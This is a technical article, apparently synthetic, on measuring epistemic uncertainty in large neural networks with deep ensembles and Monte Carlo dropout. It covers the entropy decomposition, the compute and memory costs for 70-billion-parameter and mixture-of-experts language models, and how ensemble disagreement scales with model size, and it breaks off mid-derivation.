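# Estimating epistemic uncertainty in large neural networks: the cost of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and cheaper methods

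## What epistemic uncertainty is and how it is measured

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself, and it remains even for a perfect model. A neural network that classifies images or predicts the next word normally outputs one set of probabilities that mixes the two kinds, and separating them takes extra computation. The usual methods are deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement serves as the estimate. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with different randomly chosen units switched off. Researchers developed both methods on networks that were small by today's standards. On a language model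 with tens of billions of parameters, either one multiplies an already large amount of computation, so researchers are looking for substitutes that need less.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of asking whether "kichwa" means head or tail in Swahili. A person who speaks no Swahili can only give each answer a probability of one half, the same as for a coin toss. They could resolve their uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary (it means "head"), but no reference would tell them how the coin will land.

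A language model's predictions contain the same mixture of uncertainty. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so if a model divides its probability among Sweden, Finland and Norway, the uncertainty is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many reasonable continuations, so even a perfect model would divide its probability. The probabilities might be equally spread out in both cases, so a single model's confidence is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty is present.

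Epistemic uncertainty tends to be high on niche technical subjects and on events after the end of training, according to the survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026). Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), points out that more training data can reduce it, as can a few suitable examples in the prompt for a language model.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of object that overlap heavily when a classifier sees one measurement of each object, but separate cleanly when it sees a second. Uncertainty can therefore be called "irreducible" only once the inputs are fixed. Similarly, putting the preceding paragraph before "Vänern is" removes much of the ambiguity. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026)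 accordingly treats the distinction as a modeling convention, not a property of the data. The convention is still useful as long as the estimates being compared use the same inputs and the same type of model.

Epistemic uncertainty has two sources. A trained network usually falls short of the best network of its type because the training data were limited. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this approximation uncertainty. The best network of that type may also fall short of the truth, for instance because it is too small. They call this second gap model uncertainty.

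### The posterior over weights

Most estimators are based on the same idea from Bayesian statistics. Training normally produces a single setting of the network's weights, the numbers it learns. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, but they may give different predictions for a new input. The Bayesian approach keeps all the settings and gives each a probability.

It starts from a prior, p(θ), which is a distribution over the weights θ before any data come in. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data D:

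p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the posterior. It is high for settings that were plausible to begin with and that make the observed data likely. To predict an outcome y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all the settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Epistemic uncertainty about x is low if all plausible parameter settings make the same prediction for x, and high if their predictions differ. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the predictions differ less.

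Nobody can compute these formulas exactly for a large network. The denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and the average has no closed form. Brute force is also infeasible, because even trying just ten values for each of a million weights would mean 10^1,000,000 combinations.

One can draw samples from the posterior, and in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured how much computation this takes when done with as little compromise as possible. They used a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 small training images. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over the landscape of the posterior and records where it ends up. Each recorded sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a pass through the whole training set. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's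 TPU chips. The full run used as much computation as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. They intended the method as a reference for checking methods that need less computation, not for practical use.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that sampling has since become far less computationally demanding. They report that newer samplers, given a good starting point, take roughly as long as the initial training. But they say typical applications still involve millions of parameters. The largest case they list sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, which is progress but does not give a posterior over the whole model.

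In practice, people approximate the integral with a plain average of the predictions from a few plausible weight settings, θ₁ to θ_M. Each setting is a member of an ensemble, whether it comes from a separate training run, a sampler or random dropout. Methods differ considerably in how well the members represent the posterior and in how much compute it takes to obtain them.

### Entropy and mutual information

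Given several members' predictions, one still needs a number. The standard one is built from entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of log C when all C outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, so a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats.

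The decomposition applies this formula in two places. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies, on the reasoning that any spread left inside a single plausible model reflects the outcome and not the choice of model. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference:

epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

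This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much knowing the right weights would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

Two members and two possible outcomes are enough to see how it behaves.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
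| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the top row, each member is confident, with an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325, but the two favor opposite outcomes. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693, and more than half of that, 0.368, comes from the disagreement. When both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but the mutual information is zero because the members agree. This second case corresponds to the fair coin, while the top row is closer to "kichwa".

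Mild disagreement produces little mutual information. The 60/40 pair scores 0.020, about a twentieth of the 90/10 pair's score. With M members, the mutual information cannot exceed log M, so two members can never score above 0.693, however large the vocabulary.

The measure became popular through work on choosing which data to label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the unlabeled input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the weights. Calculating this directly requires entropies over the space of weights, plus a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. But the mutual information between the label and the weights is symmetric, so it can also be calculated from entropies over labels, which are easy to compute. Houlsby and colleagues named the criterion Bayesian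 active learning by disagreement (BALD), and many papers now use that name for the mutual information itself.

The score's reliability depends on the ensemble members. In the bottom row of the table, both members might be confidently wrong, and the score would still be zero. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, stress that the score cannot detect errors shared by all members. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes that ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty at all.

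### What the estimate is for, and how to score it

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when a system can do something other than answer immediately. A classifier can abstain and pass the case to a person. A team with a limited labeling budget can pick the examples from which the model would learn most; choosing by total entropy would waste some of that budget on examples that are just noisy. A reinforcement learning agent can explore the states it has learned least about, whereas one that explores by total uncertainty might never leave a source of pure noise. A deployed model can flag out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. For text generation, Ahdritz and colleagues suggest highlighting or resampling tokens where the uncertainty is mainly epistemic, since those are where a model is liable to make facts up.

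Epistemic uncertainty does not help equally with all of these tasks. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software package, *probly*, to compare many methods on a standard image classifier. A single ordinary network was highly competitive for abstaining, but a deep ensemble and several other methods clearly beat it at spotting images far from the training data. This makes sense because either kind of uncertainty can make an answer wrong, so abstaining calls for total uncertainty, which one network already estimates fairly well. Someone who only needs a model to abstain on familiar kinds of input should probably try the single network before spending compute on anything else.

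The usual measure of how well uncertainty scores flag unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and two familiar ones score 0.2 and 0.05. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six unfamiliar-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In the Llama 3 case that Sommer and Rügamer list, sampling raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution text from 0.80 to 0.95, though the loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

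AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives 70%, the outcome occurs 70% of the time. Pretrained language models are well calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public model checkpoints, the loss on held-out text improved by less than 0.34%. But calibration is not evidence that a model has little left to learn. They give the counterexample of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language, which is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned almost nothing.

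### Where the computing cost comes from

Mutual information needs each member's prediction separately, so the basic unit of cost is the forward pass, one computation of a network's output from an input. Its size depends mostly on the number of parameters. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with p parameters needs roughly 2p operations for every token it processes. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, gives a fuller count for a prompt of T tokens:

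2pT + 4LdT² + 2dV

Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the network and V the size of the vocabulary. The middle term is for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the others. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a prompt of 1,000 tokens requires about 140 trillion operations for the parameters and under 3 trillion for attention. Because the attention term grows with the square of the prompt's length, it equals the parameter term at around 53,000 tokens.

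Language models work in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates its answer one token at a time. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains that arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while the speed of reading data from memory mostly limits decoding. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read all of it for each decoding step. Serving several requests together spreads that reading across them.

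The key-value cache makes decoding much faster. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and uses them when processing later tokens. These vectors do not change as the text grows, so the system stores them and computes only the new token's vectors at each step. Adding 500 tokens to a 1,000-token prompt requires processing about 1,500 tokens in total with the cache, but about 625,000 without it, because every step would reprocess the text from the beginning.

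The price is memory. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the size of the cache for a text of ℓ tokens as

2 × L × ℓ × d × (h_kv / h) × b

where h is the number of attention heads (units that attend in parallel), h_kv the number of separate key-value heads that they share, and b the bytes per stored number. If the same 70-billion-parameter model has 64 heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values, at two bytes each, this comes to 320 KiB per token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the same figure for a model of this size, and about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. The keys and values depend on the weights that produced them, so an ensemble member with different weights ordinarily has to process the prompt again and keep a cache of its own.

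## What a deep ensemble costs to train, store and run

Each member of a deep ensemble is a complete network, so an ensemble of M members needs about M times as much compute to train and run as a single model, and about M times as much storage. Gillis and Trappenberg call this linear scaling the method's main limitation, and think a fivefold increase could be prohibitive when even one training run is expensive.

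### The procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, introduced the procedure that researchers still use. It requires a training loss that a network minimizes by reporting the true probabilities. The ordinary log loss of classifiers and language models has this property. There are four steps:

1. Set up M networks with the same architecture and give each its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
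2. Train each network on the whole dataset, in its own random order, without any exchange between networks.
3. For a new input, run all M networks and average their predicted probabilities.
4. Measure how far each member's prediction p_m lies from the average p̄, and add up the results.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

disagreement = Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

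This sum is exactly M times the mutual information, so the two scores rank inputs identically when the ensemble size is fixed. For the two members that predicted 90/10 and 10/90, each divergence is 0.368 nats and the sum is 0.736 nats.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a random resample of the data, the same size as the original. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the original examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffled data made the members different enough, so every member gets a full training run on all the data.

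An ensemble of five networks is a compromise between prediction quality and the compute and storage required. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the log loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Adding the first four networks reduced the loss by 0.150, while adding the next five reduced it by only 0.020. These losses are for the networks' averaged prediction. Measuring how well their disagreement identifies unfamiliar inputs requires separate tests.

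### Why the members need separate training runs

Training one network and making small changes to it would take much less compute than training several, but it does not work as well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why in *Deep Ensembles*. They trained image classifiers from different random starts and compared them by the angle between their weight vectors and by the fraction of test images they labelled differently. Snapshots from a single training run were similar on both measures. Networks from different starts had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on many more images, although they were about equally accurate.

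This is because the loss, as a function of the weights, has many separate low regions, or basins, and the starting point largely determines which one a run ends in. Fort and colleagues also generated variants of a finished network by moving its weights in random directions, by applying dropout, and by sampling from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to weights from the end of training. The variants' predictions all stayed close to those of the original network. The variants did worse than independent runs, and the gap widened with harder problems and more powerful networks.

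Averaging only removes errors that the members do not share. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Averaging five members reduces the error variance by 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 40% if the correlation is 0.5. Shared errors also weaken the uncertainty estimate, because they don't make the members disagree.

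The members cannot share much of their training, either. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) recounts an earlier finding that if runs split after a certain point early in training and differ only in data order, the loss does not rise much along a straight line between their final weights. Splitting a run into five branches halfway through would save 40% of the training compute, but would probably lose much of the ensemble's diversity. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers that are small by today's standards, so it is weaker support for training every member separately when the members are large language models.

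### The bill for a 70-billion-parameter model

We can reuse the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2-byte numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives this layout for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and Apertus 70B, an open model from Swiss universities, also has it. We also assume that the example model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and that it is trained on 15 trillion tokens.

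**Training compute.** The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate how to change the weights. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights (*Checkmate*, 2025). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also counts training as three forward passes, and ignores attention because it usually came to less than 10% of the total. For the example, 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴ for its model, 7% more.

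**Weight memory.** One model's weights take up 140 GB, so they need two processors with 96 GB of memory each. An ensemble of five such models needs at least eight of these processors, or ten if each model has its own pair.

A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion and an ensemble of five takes about 700 billion. The ensemble also has to read five different sets of weights from memory, and only requests to the same member can share a read.

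**Key-value cache.** At 320 KiB per token, a text of 8,192 tokens needs about 2.7 GB.

| Cost | Formula | One model | Five members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 6ND | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.15 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Weight memory | 2 bytes × N | 140 GB | 700 GB |
| Generation compute, per token | 2N | 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations | 7 × 10¹¹ operations |
| Key-value cache, per 8,192-token text | 320 KiB × 8,192 | 2.7 GB | 13.4 GB |

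Meta's training budget for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training five 70-billion-parameter members would use 83% of that, so anyone considering the ensemble also has to consider whether one larger model would be a better use of the compute.

The table gives the cache for one text, but a server needs a cache for every text in progress. With 52 texts of 8,192 tokens each, the caches take up as much memory as the weights. One model then needs about 280 GB for both, and a five-member ensemble needs about 1.4 TB.

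Newer designs make the cache much smaller. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merge the entries of several tokens into one and store most of the numbers at lower precision. At one million tokens, their cache is about 2% of the size of a common baseline's, which has the same 8 heads of width 128 and 2-byte numbers as the example. The example model would need 328 GB per member at that length, and 2% of that is under 7 GB. An ensemble of models built this way would still need five caches, but they would no longer be a major part of its memory use.

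### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, whose router picks two of eight experts. Each token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, but all 47 billion have to be in memory because the next token may go to different experts.

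The cost formulas therefore need two values of N. Training and generation compute depend on the number of active parameters, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses as N in the 6ND rule, while weight memory depends on the total number of parameters. The cache depends on the attention layers, so adding experts does not enlarge it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the formulas, training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and each generated token takes about 98 billion, fewer than for the dense 70-billion-parameter model. But at 2 bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 3.2 TB, almost 23 times as much as the dense model's, and five members would need 16 TB. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights in 4 bits each, which reduces one model to a little over 0.8 TB and five to a little over 4 TB. For an ensemble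 of such models, memory is likely to become a problem before generation compute does.

Active parameter counts also understate the GPU time needed for training. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models matched for size, language coverage and length of training. Relative to a one-expert model, median GPU hours were 1.17 times as high with 4 experts, 1.44 times with 16 and 1.69 times with 32. Average hardware utilization fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, meaning the hardware spent a smaller share of its time on arithmetic.

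### Published training budgets

Operation counts leave out hardware inefficiency, so published GPU hours are a better guide to what an ensemble would cost. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU hours for a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $5.576 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours from general scaling formulas, which makes the reported hours plausible.

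DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It is the right figure for pricing additional ensemble members, because a team would do that work once and repeat only the final run. Five runs would cost about $27.9 million.

The table below compares this budget with others. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the hours for Olmo 3.1. The small models come from *LinMix* (2026), a paper on mixing training data, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on alignment during pretraining. The teams used different Nvidia processors, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

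| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU hours, one run | GPU hours, five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *LinMix* model | 1 billion | 32 billion | 233 | 1,165 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, smaller | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 790 | 3,950 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, larger | 3 billion | 500 billion | 6,300 | 31,500 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.38 million | 6.9 million |
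| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million | 13.9 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 6 million | about 30 million |

The Apertus entry excludes failures, downtime and other overheads. With those included, Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and use 5 GWh of electricity. Training five members would use 25 GWh.

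Teams sometimes continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continued training the existing 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, using about 2 million GPU hours and 1.1 GWh. Four more rounds of the same runs, enough for a five-member ensemble, would have added about 8 million GPU hours to the whole project's allocation of 9 million. But members that continue from the same weights do not start independently, and the findings on basins suggest that they would disagree less than members trained from scratch.

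### What can run in parallel

Ensemble members are easy to train in parallel because they exchange nothing. Doing so finishes the ensemble sooner but doesn't reduce the GPU hours or energy used. Five Apertus runs side by side would occupy 20,480 GPUs. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus has 10,752, enough for two runs at a time, so five members would take three rounds, or about 270 days.

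Members can also run in parallel, each on its own processors. The user then waits about as long as for a single model, or slightly longer if one member is slow, but all 700 GB of weights have to be in memory at once.

Alternatively, the members can run one after another on the same processors. The first member processes a whole batch of texts and saves its predictions, then the second member replaces it in memory, and so on. Memory has to hold only one model at a time, while the disk holds all five sets of weights. The job takes about five times as long, which would be too slow for a chat but may not matter for a batch that runs overnight.

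Saved predictions can take up a lot of space. Apertus has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so one full set of probabilities at 2 bytes each is 262 KB. A million token positions would produce 262 GB per member. Working in small batches avoids the problem, as does saving only the probability of the actual next token, if the chosen score needs nothing else.

### Scoring one text and generating several

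The cost of running an ensemble also depends on whether the members read the same text or each write their own.

To score a given text, each member processes all of it in one parallel pass and outputs a prediction at each position. The mutual information formula applies directly because all members condition on the same preceding text at every position. The text can be a document or an answer one member has just generated.

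Suppose one member of a five-member ensemble writes a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt and the other four score it. Each member has 70 billion parameters and processes about 1,500 tokens, so the five together perform just over 10¹⁵ operations, the same as if all five had written answers of that length. Scoring requires much less memory traffic, though. Writing the answer takes about 500 steps, and with a single user each step reads all 140 GB of weights, for a total of 70 TB. A scoring member can read its weights once, so the four scorers add about 0.6 TB in total, whereas four more writers would add 280 TB. Serving many users together narrows this gap, but scoring is still the better choice for checking finished answers.

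If the ensemble has to generate text, its members can do so jointly. At each step the system averages their predictions, picks one token and passes it to every member. The members' disagreement at each token is still well defined, and it is available during generation. But all five members have to generate each token together, each with its own cache, so every step takes as long as the slowest member.

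Members can instead generate separate answers. Once the texts diverge, which happens soon, the members' token predictions are not comparable because they follow different text. One has to compare whole answers, usually by meaning, which takes more computation. The comparison also mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since even a single model gives different answers when its tokens are sampled at random.

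### When the cost is bearable

Deep ensembles are most clearly affordable for small models. At $2 per GPU hour, five runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the table would cost about $7,900. Research groups already do more than this for other reasons. The *LinMix* experiments, for example, included 30 separate runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, which took about 7,000 GPU hours. Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, note that full ensembles of language models have mostly been limited to smaller models, and they propose ensembles whose members share most of their weights instead.

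Using the full ensemble only rarely saves compute when running it, but not when training it. If a system consults all five members on 1% of its queries and one member on the rest, average generation compute rises by only 4%. Training the four extra members of the 70-billion-parameter ensemble still takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a single model to process 180 trillion tokens. For occasional use, an ensemble of that size makes sense only if the extra models already exist or the decisions are very valuable.

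Ensembles are better suited to offline labeling, because the texts are fixed, nobody is waiting, and the members can run one after another on the same hardware. Processing a token also takes about a third of the compute of training on it. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), a single 8-billion-parameter Apertus model processed 1.7 trillion tokens to produce training targets for smaller models. This took about 4% of the compute used to pretrain it, so five members would need about 19% of the compute of one pretraining run to do the same job.

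A smaller network can learn to imitate the trained ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested for applications with little memory. If it learns only the members' average prediction, it loses the information about how much they disagree. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it must also learn their separate predictions or their disagreement score.

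## What ensemble disagreement captures as models grow

A deep ensemble can only detect errors that its members do not share. Whether it is worth several training runs therefore depends on how much of what a model has not learned varies from run to run, and on how that fraction changes with model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both in language models and found that larger models disagree less, but that their shared errors shrink even faster, so disagreement captures a growing fraction of what the models have not learned. The fraction is still small, at most about 15% in the public ensembles whose members differed only in their random seeds.

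### Visible and invisible uncertainty

A language model's loss is the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Even a model that predicted the true probabilities p would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. This minimum is the irreducible loss, E. The rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss, which equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, KL(p ‖ q).

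Let L̄ be the average loss of an ensemble's members and L_pool the loss of their pooled prediction. Subtracting L_pool and adding it back splits the members' reducible loss in two:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

The term L̄ − L_pool is the spread, the amount by which pooling improves on the average member, and it is zero if the members all agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part. The remaining error, L_pool − E, is invisible to the ensemble because pooling does not remove it. For example, all the members may be too small to represent some pattern, or may have picked up the same mistake from the same data.

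Their main analysis pools S members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and then dividing by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1. Taking −log of the pooled prediction gives L_pool = L̄ + (average of log Z), and therefore

spread = average of −log Z, where Z = Σ_y (q₁(y) × … × q_S(y))^(1/S)

The spread at a given position thus depends only on the members' predictions, so one can calculate it without knowing the next token. For the two members that predicted 90/10 and 10/90, Z is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 and the spread is 0.511 nats, compared with a mutual information of 0.368. For the 60/40 pair, both measures give 0.020. The two measures are nearly equal when disagreement is mild, and they fell at similar rates as models grew. The spread has the advantage of being an amount of loss, so one can compare it directly with the remaining error.

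Treating reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty also assumes that the model is calibrated. A calibrated model's loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, so its reducible loss is exactly the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction leaves out. An uncalibrated model's reducible loss also includes error that adjusting its probabilities would remove without giving it new knowledge. The recalibration tests on public models barely improved the loss, which suggests that this error is small, but it could be larger, since a better adjustment might have lowered the loss further.

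### Shared error falls faster than disagreement

Large models trained more than once are hard to find, which makes such a study difficult. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assembled 72 ensembles from public releases. The cleanest evidence comes from Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, three projects that trained the same models with several random seeds. To cover other sizes, they also combined models that differ in more than the seed, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. They also trained their own character-level models, which read text one byte at a time and have up to 170 million parameters. They scored all the models on web text from August 2026 to limit overlap with the training data, and measured loss in nats per byte so that models with different vocabularies were comparable.

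A small ensemble shows less disagreement than a large one, so they multiplied each spread by S/(S − 1) to estimate what an unlimited number of members would show. The result followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

spread ≈ c × N^(−γ)

A quantity that follows a power law falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in model size. The exponent γ was between 0.118 and 0.200 in the public model families, so each tenfold increase reduced the quantity by 24% to 37%. The invisible part fell by 42% to 53%.

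| Family | Parameters per member | Fall in spread, per tenfold increase | Fall in invisible part, per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 27% | 48% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 24% | 47% |
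| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 17% | 32% |

The exponents depend somewhat on which models are included in the fit. The Pythia figure for the invisible part leaves out the two smallest sizes. Over the remaining sizes, the spread falls by 37%, which narrows the gap. Pythia's seed ensembles are also the smallest of the public ones. Delphi probably deserves the most weight, because it has eleven sizes with three seeds at each.

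As Delphi grew from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters, the spread fell from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte, and the members' loss fell from 0.665 to 0.446. How much of that loss is reducible depends on the loss floor, E, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E by finding the value that best fits the losses of all the public families together. Their best estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The range ends at 0.334 because that is the lowest loss any model they tested achieved, and the floor cannot be higher.

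The choice of floor strongly affects how fast the visible share grows. Delphi's share rises from 9.3% to 14.4% over this range of sizes with a floor of 0.334, but only from 7.6% to 8.7% with a floor of 0.260. The trend would reverse if text were much more predictable than the estimate implies, with a floor below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the share grows with size, but how fast it grows is very uncertain. For members with a trillion parameters, extrapolation gives central estimates of 17% to 33% in the public families, and uncertainty about the floor alone widens that range to between 10% and 42%. The decline in the spread itself does not depend on the floor.

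Disagreement declines slowly because it persists on hard tokens. The spread fell quickly with model size on predictable tokens and much more slowly on unpredictable ones, as measured by the entropy that a separate model assigned to them. Other factors had less influence. More context changed the spread little after about the first 16 tokens, and more training data changed it little for the character-level models after 25 bytes per parameter. Specialized text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, generally produced a higher spread than web text, but the spread still fell with model size.

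### Does disagreement point to the right tokens?

An average share does not show whether the ensemble disagrees most where its members are most wrong. To check this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues replaced the unknown true probabilities with a stronger model's predictions, using Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs, for example. At each position, they averaged the divergence between the stronger model's prediction and each member's, and used this average as the reducible loss. This test needs no estimate of the floor, and the visible share again grew overall with size in all five families.

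They then tried to predict the reducible loss from three scores: the spread, the entropy of a single member's prediction, and a linear probe. The probe is a small regression on a single member's internal activations and follows the method of Ahdritz and colleagues. The table gives R² on held-out positions for the largest members in each public family. A perfect predictor scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

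| Family | Spread | Entropy | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

This is the best argument in the study for using an ensemble, since the entropy of one large model is a poor guide to how much of its loss is reducible. There are reasons for caution, though. Entropy beat the spread at every size of the character-level models. The probe had only 1,152 training examples, so its poor result is weak evidence about probes with more data. The stand-ins for Qwen and Delphi come from the same families as the members, so any error that the whole family shares is not counted as error.

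### The same budget spent on one larger model

If Delphi's power law continues to hold at seven times the size of its largest models, pooling the five-member ensemble of 70-billion-parameter models would lower the loss by about 0.0085 nats per byte compared with the average member. That is a small reduction compared with the 0.046 from Delphi's step from 3.4 billion to 9.7 billion parameters, although that step also used more training data.

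Because the spread falls more slowly than the benefit of extra size, this comparison should improve for ensembles as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive the point where it tips. Suppose a single model's loss contains a term a × N^(−α) that shrinks with size. Instead of training S members with N parameters each, one could train a single model with S × N parameters on the same data, for about the same compute. Its loss would be lower than a member's by

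a × (1 − S^(−α)) × N^(−α)

Pooling the S members would lower the loss by

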